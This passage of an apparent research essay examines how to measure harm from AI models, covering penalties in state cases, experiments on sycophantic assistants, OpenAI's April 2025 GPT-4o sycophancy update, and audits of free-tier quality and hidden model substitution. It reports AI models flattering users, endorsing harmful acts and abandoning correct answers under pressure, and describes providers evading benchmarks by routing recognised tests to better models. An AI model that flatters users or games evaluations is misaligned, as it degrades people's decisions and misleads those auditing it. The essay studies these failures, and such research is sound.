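New Mexico's case against Meta shows how a court can calculate a large penalty without estimating users' losses. The state accused the company of telling the public that its platforms were safe for children when it knew that they were not. In March 2026 a jury found two kinds of violation, misrepresentation and unconscionable practices, and applied each to 37,500 users. State law allowed up to $5,000 per violation, so the penalty was

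37,500 × 2 × $5,000 = $375 million

New Mexico had asked for more than $2 billion by applying the same formula to 207,800 monthly teenage users, according to KANW's *Santa Fe jury awards New Mexico $375M in Meta child exploitation case* (2026). The jury did not explain in court why it used the lower number of 37,500, but a juror later said it was the panel's estimate of how many teenagers in the state may have been affected, Quartz reported. KANW calculated that this was a quarter of New Mexico's teenagers, which implies a total of about 150,000. The state's user count was therefore larger than its teenage population, perhaps because many teenagers had accounts on both Facebook and Instagram.

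In August a judge added $567 million to address harm to young people's mental health and ordered five years of supervised changes to the platforms, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026). The total came to $942 million. The same month, Meta agreed to a settlement worth up to $18 billion with nearly every state. Parties settle partly to avoid the risk of a trial, so the size of a settlement is a poor measure of what users lost.

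The count of violations matters even more in Florida, where the maximum penalty is $10,000 per violation if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. Florida says that millions of people there use ChatGPT. The maximum would be $10 billion if each of a million users counted as one violation, but $10,000 if a misleading campaign counted as a single violation.

In Europe, the maximum fine depends on the size of the company. It is 6% of worldwide annual turnover under the DSA, and 7% or €35 million, whichever is higher, for practices that the AI Act bans. Those limits would be about $2.1 billion and $2.5 billion for OpenAI, based on the roughly $35 billion in revenue it has projected for 2026. Regulators must still set a proportionate fine below the limit, so evidence of how serious the harm was can affect the amount.

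Penalties usually go to the state. To compensate users, a court generally has to decide who lost something and how much, and so faces the same difficulties of pricing attention and data.

### Evidence that only companies hold

Regulators can obtain evidence that would also help the economists and psychologists. The results of a company's own experiments are the most useful. Suppose a provider tests a version of its assistant that ends every answer with a question. It finds that users spend 5% more time chatting and complain twice as often that they can't stop, then gives that version to everyone. Outsiders would see only that the assistant asks more questions, but the test results would show how the change affected users and that the company knew this before the release.

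Retention figures and complaint logs are harder to interpret by themselves. People may keep returning because an assistant is useful or because they depend on it, and they complain only about problems they notice. Like OpenAI's figures on distress, both are most useful for comparing versions of an assistant.

American authorities can demand such records before they file a case. When Alabama investigated a hacking incident involving OpenAI in August 2026, it subpoenaed all potentially relevant documents, data and information (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). But much of what authorities obtain remains confidential unless it comes out at a trial or in a report, which can take years. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its findings in September 2024,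 and a report on assistants that took as long would describe models no longer in use.

Once the DSA's duties apply to ChatGPT, researchers approved by national regulators can request internal data to study the risks that OpenAI has to assess. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the research group AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Other researchers can collect publicly accessible data from the service, but this is of limited use because most conversations are private. Goutbeek adds that some failures appear only in long conversations, so outside tests with a few short questions would miss them.

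### The charge of arbitrary enforcement

Critics object that regulators who don't have to measure harm can punish whatever they dislike. The New Mexico penalty gives this some support, since the same conduct would have cost Meta more than five times as much if the jury had accepted the state's count. In Florida, a penalty of $10,000 per user would be thousands of times the $2 or $3 a year that ChatGPT's ads bring in per non-paying user. A company that expects such penalties might withdraw useful features, or the free tier itself, which would leave most of its users worse off.

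When the FTC proposed restrictions on television advertising to children in 1978, opponents raised a similar objection, accusing the agency of acting as a national nanny. In 1980 Congress stopped it from using its power over unfair practices to adopt the restrictions, and the FTC issued its policy statement on consumer injury the same year. In 1994 Congress put the three-part test into law and barred the agency from relying mainly on public policy to call a practice unfair. Florida's courts still accept an older definition, under which a practice can be unfair if it offends public policy and is immoral or unethical. The objection is much stronger against that definition than against the federal one.

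Supporters of judging conduct reply that having to prove misconduct limits what regulators can do. In a deception case, regulators must identify a claim, show that it was likely to mislead reasonable people and persuade a court. Supporters can also argue that ignoring harm until someone measures it is arbitrary too, because it treats the harm as zero in the meantime. That would reward a company for keeping its experiments secret.

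Judging conduct is a good way to decide whether a company broke the law, but a weaker way to decide what should happen next. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the world should accept some bad things in return for the technology's benefits. She replied that the attorneys general refuse to accept that. Benefits don't excuse lying about safety. But when a court or legislature decides how to change a product that many people find useful, it has to consider what those people would lose.

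Proposals to restrict advertising raise this problem. In 2026 Senator Edward Markey introduced the Youth AI Privacy Act, which would ban chatbot advertising to minors. Goutbeek would restrict ads on assistants that people of any age use for emotional support or therapy. Supporters can defend both proposals without estimating the harm, because children and people in distress are easier to exploit, but the ads also help pay for the service.

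*Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) models this trade-off for a single provider that chooses the quality, advertising and price of each of its plans. Limiting ads makes the cheaper plans more useful, which gives subscribers a better alternative and forces the provider to offer them a better deal. But a complete ban removes the revenue that made it worthwhile to serve some users well, so in some settings consumers as a group do best with a moderate limit. The model does not treat children separately or allow for competition between providers, so it cannot show that Markey's ban would be a mistake. It does show that a ban can hurt the people it is meant to protect, though how likely that is depends on quantities that have to be measured.

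A narrower rule would need less evidence. The NYU Stern Center suggests prohibiting paid influence over an assistant's answers, and Goutbeek offers the same ban as a fallback if his wider restriction on ads proves politically impossible. The ban would not affect separate, labelled ads. When Goutbeek wrote in April 2026, no major provider sold such influence, so a ban would not have removed revenue that funded free services.

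## Do users' choices show whether flattery harms them?

If users prefer a more flattering assistant, their ratings, return visits and willingness to accept (WTA) will all rise, even if they have started to make worse decisions. Choices are misleading in this way only if flattery makes people worse off and they want it anyway. Several experiments from 2026 test one or both of these conditions, and their results are mixed.

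### How to measure flattery

An assistant that agrees with a user who is right isn't flattering her, so researchers need a standard for how much agreement is too much. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, used other people's judgements. They calculated how often replies endorsed what the user had done or planned to do, leaving out replies that took no clear side:

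endorsement rate = replies that endorse the action / (replies that endorse it + replies that reject it)

Across three sets of questions, 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, which appears to mean 49 percentage points. On requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time and the models did so about 87% of the time on average. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases and the forum's readers in none. The models also endorsed 47% of harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

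The readers' rate was zero because the researchers picked only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. Another group of people would probably have sided with a few of those writers, although the finding held when Cheng and colleagues used other human judges. The rate also excludes most replies, since for the median model only 885 answers to the 3,027 requests for advice took a clear side.

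Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, compared the answers an assistant gave to users who leaned in opposite directions, so they needed no human standard. They listed 201 arguments that bear on 30 decisions and had an AI model mark which ones the assistant raised. The assistant was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument for an option if the user had said she leaned toward it. In the average conversation, 62% of the assistant's arguments supported the user's leaning. This method shows one-sidedness well, but it weights weak and strong arguments equally.

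Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, used a stricter test that counts complete reversals. They asked 17 models whether everyday choices were good or bad, 30 times for each choice. They kept the topics on which a model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, then asked again after stating a preference opposite to that answer. Gemini 3 Flash reversed 5% of its answers, and Mistral 7B, a small open model, reversed 56%.

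An audit's verdict on an assistant can depend on which kind of flattery it measures. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested several versions of one model, including an ordinary version and one told to flatter heavily. The two scored about the same on praise. When users said they liked a piece of work, the ordinary version gave it warmer feedback in 95% of comparisons and the heavy flatterer in 90%. But when users kept pressing for a wrong answer, the ordinary version ended up right on 60% of questions and the heavy flatterer on only 9%.

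### One conversation about a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues tested the effects of flattery on 2,405 people in the United States. In two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where an online forum had sided against them, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In a third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model over eight exchanges. The flattering model endorsed users about as often as commercial assistants do.

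The table shows how flattery changed people's answers compared with criticism, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, 804 people | +2.07 (62%) | −1.34 (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, 801 people | +1.55 (43%) | −1.04 (21%) |
| Real conflict, 800 people | +1.03 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. Yet people rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher for quality, generally reported 6 to 9% more trust, and said they were 13% more likely to return for similar advice. Participants who believed a person had written the reply trusted it more than those who thought it came from an AI, but flattery affected both groups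 about equally.

In the imagined disputes, flattery left people further from the truth, at least by the forum's standard. But nobody knows who was right in the real conflicts, so the critical model may have persuaded some people to apologise when they had done nothing wrong.

### Thirty decisions with and without an assistant

Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,510 people in the US ten decisions each, drawn from 30 that economists often study. The decisions included how to invest, how much to give a stranger and how much tax someone owed, and most involved real money. Participants first said which way they were leaning. For each decision, the researchers then randomly chose whether the participant decided alone, talked to an ordinary assistant for about three minutes, or talked to a version instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

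They measured the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions, for example towards giving a lot and giving little:

gap = average choice of people leaning up − average choice of people leaning down

If flattery pushes people further the way they already lean, it should widen the gap between the choices of people leaning up and those of people leaning down. Without a chat, that gap was 1.03 standard deviations. The ordinary assistant lowered the choices of people leaning up by 0.11 and raised those of people leaning down by 0.10, so the gap shrank by 0.22 (calculated before rounding), or about a fifth, even though the assistant was clearly sycophantic. Of 249 researchers who answered a survey about the experiment, 82% had expected the gap to widen.

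Tested separately, 10 of the 30 decisions showed a narrower gap and one showed a wider gap. The statistical test was loose and would produce about three false alarms in 30 attempts, so the one wider gap, on a question about what people would pay for coffee, may well be a false alarm.

A narrower gap isn't always an improvement. A cautious person and a bold one should invest differently, and advice that moved both towards the middle might help neither. Decisions with a correct answer provide better evidence of a benefit, and on these the ordinary assistant improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. People also became more confident in their choices, but flattery could raise confidence without improving the choices.

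More flattery removed nearly all of the convergence. In the version with extra instructions, 77% of the arguments favoured the user's leaning, and the gap was only 0.03 standard deviations smaller than when people decided without a chat. That difference could easily be due to chance.

Participants liked this version slightly less, rating it 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment on a five-point scale. Overall, about 65% chose the same chatbot for a later decision, but participants were 1.5 percentage points less likely to do so with this version. Their choice had a small chance of taking effect, so they had some reason to answer honestly.

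This is evidence against an unlimited demand for flattery, but it also casts doubt on measuring harm through users' choices. The extra flattery removed most of the assistant's effect on decisions, yet demand fell so little that the researchers could barely distinguish the drop from chance, so a regulator who tracked only whether users came back would have missed the loss.

Conlon and Schwardmann also sent their opening questions to 102 other models, including those behind the leading assistants of September 2026. All 102 favoured the user's leaning, but about three-quarters did so less than the ordinary assistant in the experiment. The researchers found no rise in sycophancy since 2024.

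### Why the results differ

The most important difference between the studies is the baseline. Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with criticism, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a sycophantic assistant with no advice at all. In the chats about real conflicts, people rated themselves at about 5.2 out of 7 for being in the right after flattery and about 4.2 after criticism. Flattery caused the whole difference if people who consulted nobody would have said 4.2, but criticism caused it if they would have said 5.2. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group to distinguish these cases, and they found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

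A later experiment suggests that criticism may explain part of the effect. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a flattering assistant with a neutral one in a study of 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, flattery did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's point of view less. Flattered participants might still have been less willing to apologise, so the result weakens the earlier finding but does not overturn it.

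The studies also measured different outcomes. Cheng and colleagues mostly asked people what they believed and intended, and someone who says she won't apologise may later do so. Conlon and Schwardmann recorded decisions, most of which had financial consequences.

An assistant also gets less of the information it needs about a quarrel than about a tax problem. A tax question contains everything the assistant needs, so its answer can be useful even if it flatters the user. In a quarrel, the assistant hears only one side, and the user may have left out the facts most likely to change her mind. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective.

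It is hard to say which assistant flattered more, because the two research teams used different measures to compare their assistants with commercial ones, and an assistant can endorse a plan while listing objections to it. The amount of flattery clearly mattered within Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, where people converged less when the assistant gave a larger share of supporting arguments.

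Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect flattery and allow for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user thinks her leaning has a 60% chance of being right. Her assistant agrees with 80% of right leanings and 40% of wrong ones. If she knows this, its agreement should raise her confidence to 75% and its disagreement should lower it to 33%. It will agree 64% of the time, so on average her confidence stays at 60%:

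0.64 × 75% + 0.36 × 33% ≈ 60%

Now suppose she believes it agrees with only 20% of wrong leanings. Agreement then raises her confidence to 86%, disagreement lowers it to 27%, and her average confidence rises to 65%. She becomes overconfident because the assistant flatters more than she thinks. This would explain why an unusually flattering version did more harm than an ordinary one. It also fits the finding that people who used AI at least weekly converged more than others, though they may differ from occasional users in other ways.

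Users find it harder to allow for flattery when an assistant chooses the evidence as well as giving an opinion. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked 557 people to guess the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6, which was that all three were even. After each guess, an assistant supplied another example. When it took examples from a random list, 29.5% of people found the rule, compared with 5.9% when an ordinary GPT-5.1 assistant chose them. Someone who guesses "add two each time" and then sees 8, 10, 12 may feel more certain, but she has learned nothing, because the example fits both her guess and the real rule.

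The baseline is again different here, so this result may not contradict Conlon and Schwardmann's, although it looks like the opposite. Nobody in the number experiment worked alone, and earlier research found that people working alone also tend to test examples that fit their guess. An ordinary assistant can therefore be worse than unbiased evidence without being worse than no help.

### Three weeks of personal advice

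Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a longer trial with 1,364 people in the US. One group had a flattering assistant, another a neutral one and a third a challenging one, while a fourth group had none. Those with an assistant each had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user's plan was questionable, so that agreeing with it could do harm.

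People who used the flattering assistant ended up less satisfied with their social lives than those who used the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations). They were also more inclined to seek advice from the assistant relative to friends and family. Flattery did not significantly change their emotional well-being, how much time they spent with other people, how understood they felt by others, or how willing they were to admit they might be wrong.

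The harm is therefore small and limited to some outcomes. The researchers had planned to treat social satisfaction as an exploratory measure, so another trial should check that result. The comparison with a neutral assistant is still the right one for a regulator who wants to know whether less flattery would serve users better.

In a separate experiment, 500 people had short chats with all three versions, without labels, and chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the flattering version. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

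Together, these two experiments are the best evidence that people choose an assistant that leaves them slightly worse off. But the people who made the choice had talked to each version for only three turns, and they were not the people whose satisfaction fell. Someone who had used both versions for three weeks might choose differently.

### What users notice

Most people in that experiment preferred flattery to neutrality, but Conlon and Schwardmann's participants did not want more flattery than an ordinary assistant gave. Both results make sense if approval rises with flattery up to a point and then levels off. Naveed and Fain found this pattern when 200 people each discussed public policy with one of four versions of GPT-5.4 mini. The ratings below use a five-point scale and are relative to the version that put accuracy first. The accuracy figures come from a separate test in which a simulated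 user kept arguing for a wrong answer.

| Version | Right after pressure | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 82% | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary | 60% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly flattering | 45% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Heavily flattering | 9% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

Users rated the most accurate version worst, and their ratings of the other three did not differ detectably. However, they were discussing opinions and may never have seen the factual errors. The accurate version may also have seemed cold, because the instructions changed its tone as well as its willingness to disagree. In a second study, 198 people used the same four versions to improve their emails, and the quality of the final emails did not differ detectably between versions.

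Some users recognise flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines 3,600 Reddit posts about ChatGPT and their comments. Users described testing ChatGPT with deliberately bad business ideas, comparing its answers with those of Claude or Gemini, and pretending to be someone else. Others valued the affirmation, especially if they were isolated or dealing with trauma. People who post about flattery have already noticed it, so the study cannot show how many users miss it.

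Users can easily spot gushing praise, but they may mistake a one-sided answer for a balanced one. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants often called the flattering model "objective" or "fair". Jiang and colleagues trained software to detect, from the reply alone, when a model had changed sides to please a user. Given one reply in which the model had changed sides and one in which it had not, their best detector would tell them apart about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A user who sees only one answer has the same difficulty, although, unlike the detector, she knows what she told the assistant.

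People seem to judge advice more harshly once they see its consequences. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude conversations with more potential to undermine users' judgement received higher ratings. However, ratings fell below average where users had acted on the advice and showed regret. The timing of a rating therefore matters, and most providers collect ratings within seconds of an answer.

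### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In training, OpenAI scores a model's replies and adjusts the model to produce more of the kind that score well. When it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that several changes, including this one, probably combined to weaken the part of the score that had kept flattery in check.

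Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of people who had the old one. The users seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. It finished releasing the update on 25 April.

The new version of ChatGPT validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and it began restoring the previous version the next day. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

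OpenAI relied on users' approval both to train the update and to test it, and was misled each time. However, user feedback was also among the signals that led OpenAI to withdraw the update within days of its release. The public noticed what a small trial had missed, perhaps because the flattery was so obvious, and a subtler change might have stayed in place. OpenAI published no figures on how strongly users had preferred the new version and did not measure whether it harmed them. The episode therefore shows that users' ratings can favour a model its maker considers unacceptable, but not how much that model harmed users.

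OpenAI admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice people come to regret, but it would help less with someone who has grown less satisfied with her friends and has no reason to connect this with her assistant. OpenAI also said it would test for sycophancy before future launches and could block a release because of a model's behaviour, even when users' ratings were good.

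### An experiment that would settle the question

No experiment has yet measured both how flattery affects people and how much money those same people would want in exchange for giving it up. A provider could do this by randomly dividing free users who agree to take part into three groups for three months. One group would keep the current assistant, and another would get a version that is just as warm but agrees less often. The last group would receive money to use no assistant, which would show whether a flattering assistant is still better than none.

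The researchers would record ratings and return visits, and measure WTA with real offers at the beginning and end of the study. They would also need outcomes that don't depend on the user's opinion of the assistant. For example, they could give users decisions whose right answers become known later, such as forecasts, and ask the other person in a user's quarrel whether it had been resolved.

A study with about 400 people per group would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in one of these outcomes. Detecting a difference in WTA would require many more people, because their answers vary so widely. A cheaper method would be to have users spend a month with each version, unlabeled and in random order, and then ask how much they would need to be paid to keep the one they liked less.

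If the flattering version led to worse outcomes and users still wanted more money to give it up, economists using ratings, retention or WTA would count this harm as a benefit. If WTA fell along with the outcomes, and by enough to detect, economists could keep using it. Repeating the offers after users had learned the trial's results would show whether they still wanted the flattery.

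## Can outsiders tell when the free version gets worse?

A free assistant can get worse by making more mistakes, even if it doesn't become more flattering. An authority that accuses a dominant provider of letting its free service decline has to show that the decline happened. The SSNDQ test also assumes that people can recognise a small fall in quality. The provider knows what it changed and when, but everyone else has to work it out from the assistant's answers.

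### Worse answers, fewer messages and wider gaps

An assistant picks its words partly at random, so it can answer a question well once and badly an hour later, even if nobody has changed it. Providers also replace models, and they don't always name the one in use. In May 2026, researchers who put questions about dental braces to four assistants could not find out which model Microsoft's Copilot was running. They acknowledge in *Patient-Facing AI Chatbot Treatment-Direction Advice in Orthodontic Health Communication* that this limits anyone's ability to repeat the test.

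Message limits also make it harder to tell whether the free version has gotten worse. According to BGR's *Does ChatGPT Plus Give More Accurate Answers?*, free users of GPT-5 got 10 messages every five hours before ChatGPT switched them to a smaller model, GPT-5 mini. OpenAI has since reportedly lifted the cap on free text chats. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main model answers 85% of questions correctly and the smaller one 70%. Someone who sends 20 messages in five hours gets correct answers to 77.5% of them. If the provider cuts the allowance from 10 messages to 5, that share falls to about 74%, although neither model has changed. Someone who sends only four messages is unaffected. Auditors should therefore test each model separately and record the message limit alongside the results.

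Outsiders also need to distinguish a decline over time from a gap between the free and paid versions. If the free version goes from 70% correct in January to 76% in July while the paid one goes from 80% to 90%, free users have a better assistant than before but are further behind subscribers. The wider gap doesn't prove harm, because subscribers pay for the extra computing. Comparing the assistant with its rivals' free versions would better show whether competition would have given free users more.

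### Asking the same questions again

The most obvious way to detect a decline is to ask a fixed set of questions with known answers, then ask them again a month later. The number of questions needed in each period, if the two sets of results are independent, is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of correct answers before and after. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. For a fall from 80% to 77%,

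n = 7.84 × (0.160 + 0.177) / 0.0009 ≈ 2,900

A fall half as large, from 80% to 78.5%, would take about 11,500 questions in each period.

Asking the same questions both times can greatly reduce the number needed, because the auditor can ignore every question whose result stays the same. If 6% of questions go from right to wrong and 3% go from wrong to right, about 780 questions are enough. But if an unchanged model often gets a question right one day and wrong the next, these random changes hide the real ones, and the auditor has to ask each question several times.

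The best-known early study of this kind shows how a question set can mislead. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 98% to 2% in three months. Critics pointed out that every number in the test was prime. GPT-4 had mostly switched from answering "prime" to answering "not prime", and the same change would have looked like a huge improvement if the set had contained no primes. The researchers then tested equal numbers of primes and non-primes and found that accuracy had fallen from 84% to 51%, about what guessing would achieve.

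A provider can defeat a fixed set of test questions by recognising them and sending them to a better model, a tactic that *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) calls benchmark evasion. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore recommends questions that look like ordinary traffic. The set can also lose its value without any cheating if the questions and answers end up in a new model's training data, because the model's score will rise even if it is no better at anything else.

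New questions avoid this problem. For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,100 questions from same-day BBC reports and put them to six AI models over two weeks in February 2026. The best models answered more than 90% of multiple-choice questions correctly, but their accuracy fell by 11 to 13% when they had to answer in their own words. A change of format between two audits could therefore look like a decline several times larger than the three points in the example. The news also varies in difficulty from week to week, so new questions are better for comparing several assistants on one day than for tracking one assistant over a year.

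### Blind grading by people

Many answers cannot be marked simply right or wrong. The largest study of this kind is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions about the news to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Without knowing which assistant had written them, 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers.

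The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers, the figure that Florida cites in its lawsuit against OpenAI. But many of these answers were not factually wrong. Across all answers, 31% had significant sourcing problems, such as a link that did not support the claim, and 20% had significant inaccuracies. A regulator interested only in accuracy would have seen little difference between the four assistants, whose inaccuracy rates ranged from 18 to 22%. But Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, three times ChatGPT's rate.

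Human graders can notice misleading quotations, missing context and unjustified confidence, which a fixed answer key would not detect, but their results depend on what they count as a failure. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a Forum AI study in which nearly 36% of chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error. This is compatible with the 90% accuracy that Suzgun and his co-authors found, because a long answer gives an assistant more chances to be wrong. If each statement has a 96% chance of being correct, 34% of answers with ten statements will contain an error, as will 56% of answers with twenty. An assistant that starts writing longer answers can therefore appear to get worse even if each statement is as reliable as before.

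A smaller BBC study from six months earlier allows a comparison over time. The share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole drop, since the margin of error is about 8 points if the answers are independent. The share with accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which is within the margin of error.

The 14-point improvement combines a change over time with a difference between tiers, so it doesn't measure how much the free versions improved. The BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free versions of all four assistants in the second. If the paid versions were better than the free ones in the first round, the free ones improved by more than 14 points. The second round also had fewer questions about fast-moving stories, which are difficult for assistants, and this would make the improvement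 look larger than it was.

A provider could easily have recognised the broadcasters' test, because the recommended prompts began with a request to use a particular broadcaster's sources. Broadcasters that normally block assistants from their websites also lifted the blocks during the test, so ordinary users may have received different answers. There is no evidence that any provider took advantage of this.

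Grading by hand is also slow. By the time the EBU published its results in October 2025, GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as the default model in free ChatGPT. The EBU's 45% figure was still circulating in July 2026, when Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reported the EBU's demand that AI companies be accountable for accuracy. To measure a decline, graders would need to mark old and new answers together in random order. If they marked them in separate rounds, they might become stricter over time, and the assistant would seem to have got worse even if it hadn't.

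### Comparing free and paid versions

Asking both tiers the same questions on the same day removes most of these problems. In *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, Amandeep Jutla and colleagues wrote 79 messages that showed signs of psychosis, such as delusions or hallucinations, and 79 similar messages that did not. In August 2025 they sent every message to free ChatGPT without an account, to the paid default (GPT-5) and to the previous paid default (GPT-4o). Two clinicians rated how appropriate the answers were without knowing which version had produced them.

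All three versions did much worse on the psychotic messages. PsyPost reported that the odds of a less appropriate rating were about 26 times as high as for ordinary messages in the free version, and about 8 times as high in paid GPT-5. Because these are ratios of odds, the free version didn't necessarily give three times as many bad answers as the paid one. If 5% of answers to ordinary messages were inappropriate in both versions, about 58% of the free version's answers to psychotic messages would be inappropriate, compared with 30% of the paid version's.

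The figure for the free version is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of 12 to 54, according to NEI's *This Month in Psychopharmacology*. Even so, GPT-5 did better than the free version in a direct comparison. This is good evidence of a gap between tiers in August 2025, on a subject where bad answers can be dangerous. It doesn't show whether the free version had got worse, and people who log in to a free account may get a different model from those who don't.

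A larger comparison found differences that are harder to rank. *AI conversation audit* (Scherr, 2026) generated 1,320 health conversations on 5 March 2026, covering 11 subjects such as diabetes and mental health. Three OpenAI models answered each question 20 times, which averages out much of the random variation. The table gives the length and reading ease of their answers. Higher reading-ease scores mean easier text, and American health authorities recommend a score of about 60 to 80 for patients.

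| Model | Users, according to Scherr | Average words | Reading ease |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Free, until February 2026 | 227 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5.2-chat | Free, from then on | 305 | 41.8 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | Paying | 423 | 42.8 |

On these figures, free users got easier answers when the model changed and almost caught up with subscribers. But the EBU listed GPT-5 as the free default by October 2025, so many free users had probably stopped using GPT-4o as their main model months before the change Scherr describes. When researchers disagree about which model free users had, they cannot reliably say whether the service improved.

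Scherr also found that the paid model had the least warm tone and the highest bias scores. The bias result is weak because an automated classifier's scores for six kinds of bias, including gender, religion and length, rose and fell almost together across answers. The classifier was probably responding to some general feature of the text, and Scherr cautions that its scores do not confirm actual bias. The study did not measure whether the health advice was correct.

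The conversations also went through OpenAI's API, which lets developers use a model in their own software. Answers in the ChatGPT app may differ because the app adds its own instructions and settings. A provider could therefore make the free app worse without this kind of audit detecting it. Comparing the free and paid tiers in the app would solve that problem, but it would still miss a decline that affected both equally.

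### Testing whether the model is the one promised

Some researchers look for a change of model instead of a change in quality. Their methods come from the market for API access, where a company can charge for one model and secretly answer some requests with a cheaper one. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that can detect this from the text alone. The auditor runs a copy of the promised model and calculates how surprising each returned answer is to it:

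z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation of surprise

Surprise is high when an answer contains words that the model considered unlikely. Answers from the promised model should have a z near zero, and very few should exceed 3. Honest providers differ in how randomly they set the model to choose its words, which shifts the z values of all the answers together. The test adjusts for that shift, counts the answers that still exceed 3, and raises an alarm if there are more than honest settings would produce.

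The *API-TAIL* test had at least a 69% chance of detecting the switch in 13 of 16 experiments when about 20 of 200 requests went to a substitute. Its false-alarm rate was at most 7% for each of the 26 honest services in the main test. The 200 requests cost less than 16 cents and took a few minutes of computing. Two earlier tests, including the rank-based one, never detected the switch under comparable conditions. But *API-TAIL* was much less reliable when the substitute was an earlier release of the same model, with a chance of detection between 0 and 69%.

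Outsiders cannot use this test on ChatGPT or Gemini, because it requires a copy of the promised model, and OpenAI and Google keep theirs secret. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a method that needs only answers from the official service. They sent selected questions to companies that resell access to well-known models, and compared the answers with the known "fingerprints" of different models. Eleven of the 24 model services they checked failed. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through the official API and about 37% through the resellers. By the earlier formula, fewer than 20 questions would be enough to detect a difference that large.

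Those resellers were unofficial businesses, mostly run anonymously, so their record is weak evidence of how OpenAI or Google treats free users. But it shows that substitution happens when customers cannot check what they are buying. A provider that wanted to avoid detection could use a substitute model for only a small share of answers, or choose one similar to the original.

These tests detect a different model, but not necessarily a worse one, so an upgrade would also trigger them. A free plan may not promise a particular model, so switching models may not break any promise. The same model can also get worse when its provider changes its settings or hidden instructions. *API-TAIL* deliberately treats many such changes as honest to avoid false alarms.

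### A fault that users noticed first

In spring 2026, changes of this kind worsened Claude Code, a programming tool that Anthropic sells with its paid plans. The case concerns paying users, but Anthropic's account, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, shows what any outside audit would face. It describes three separate causes.

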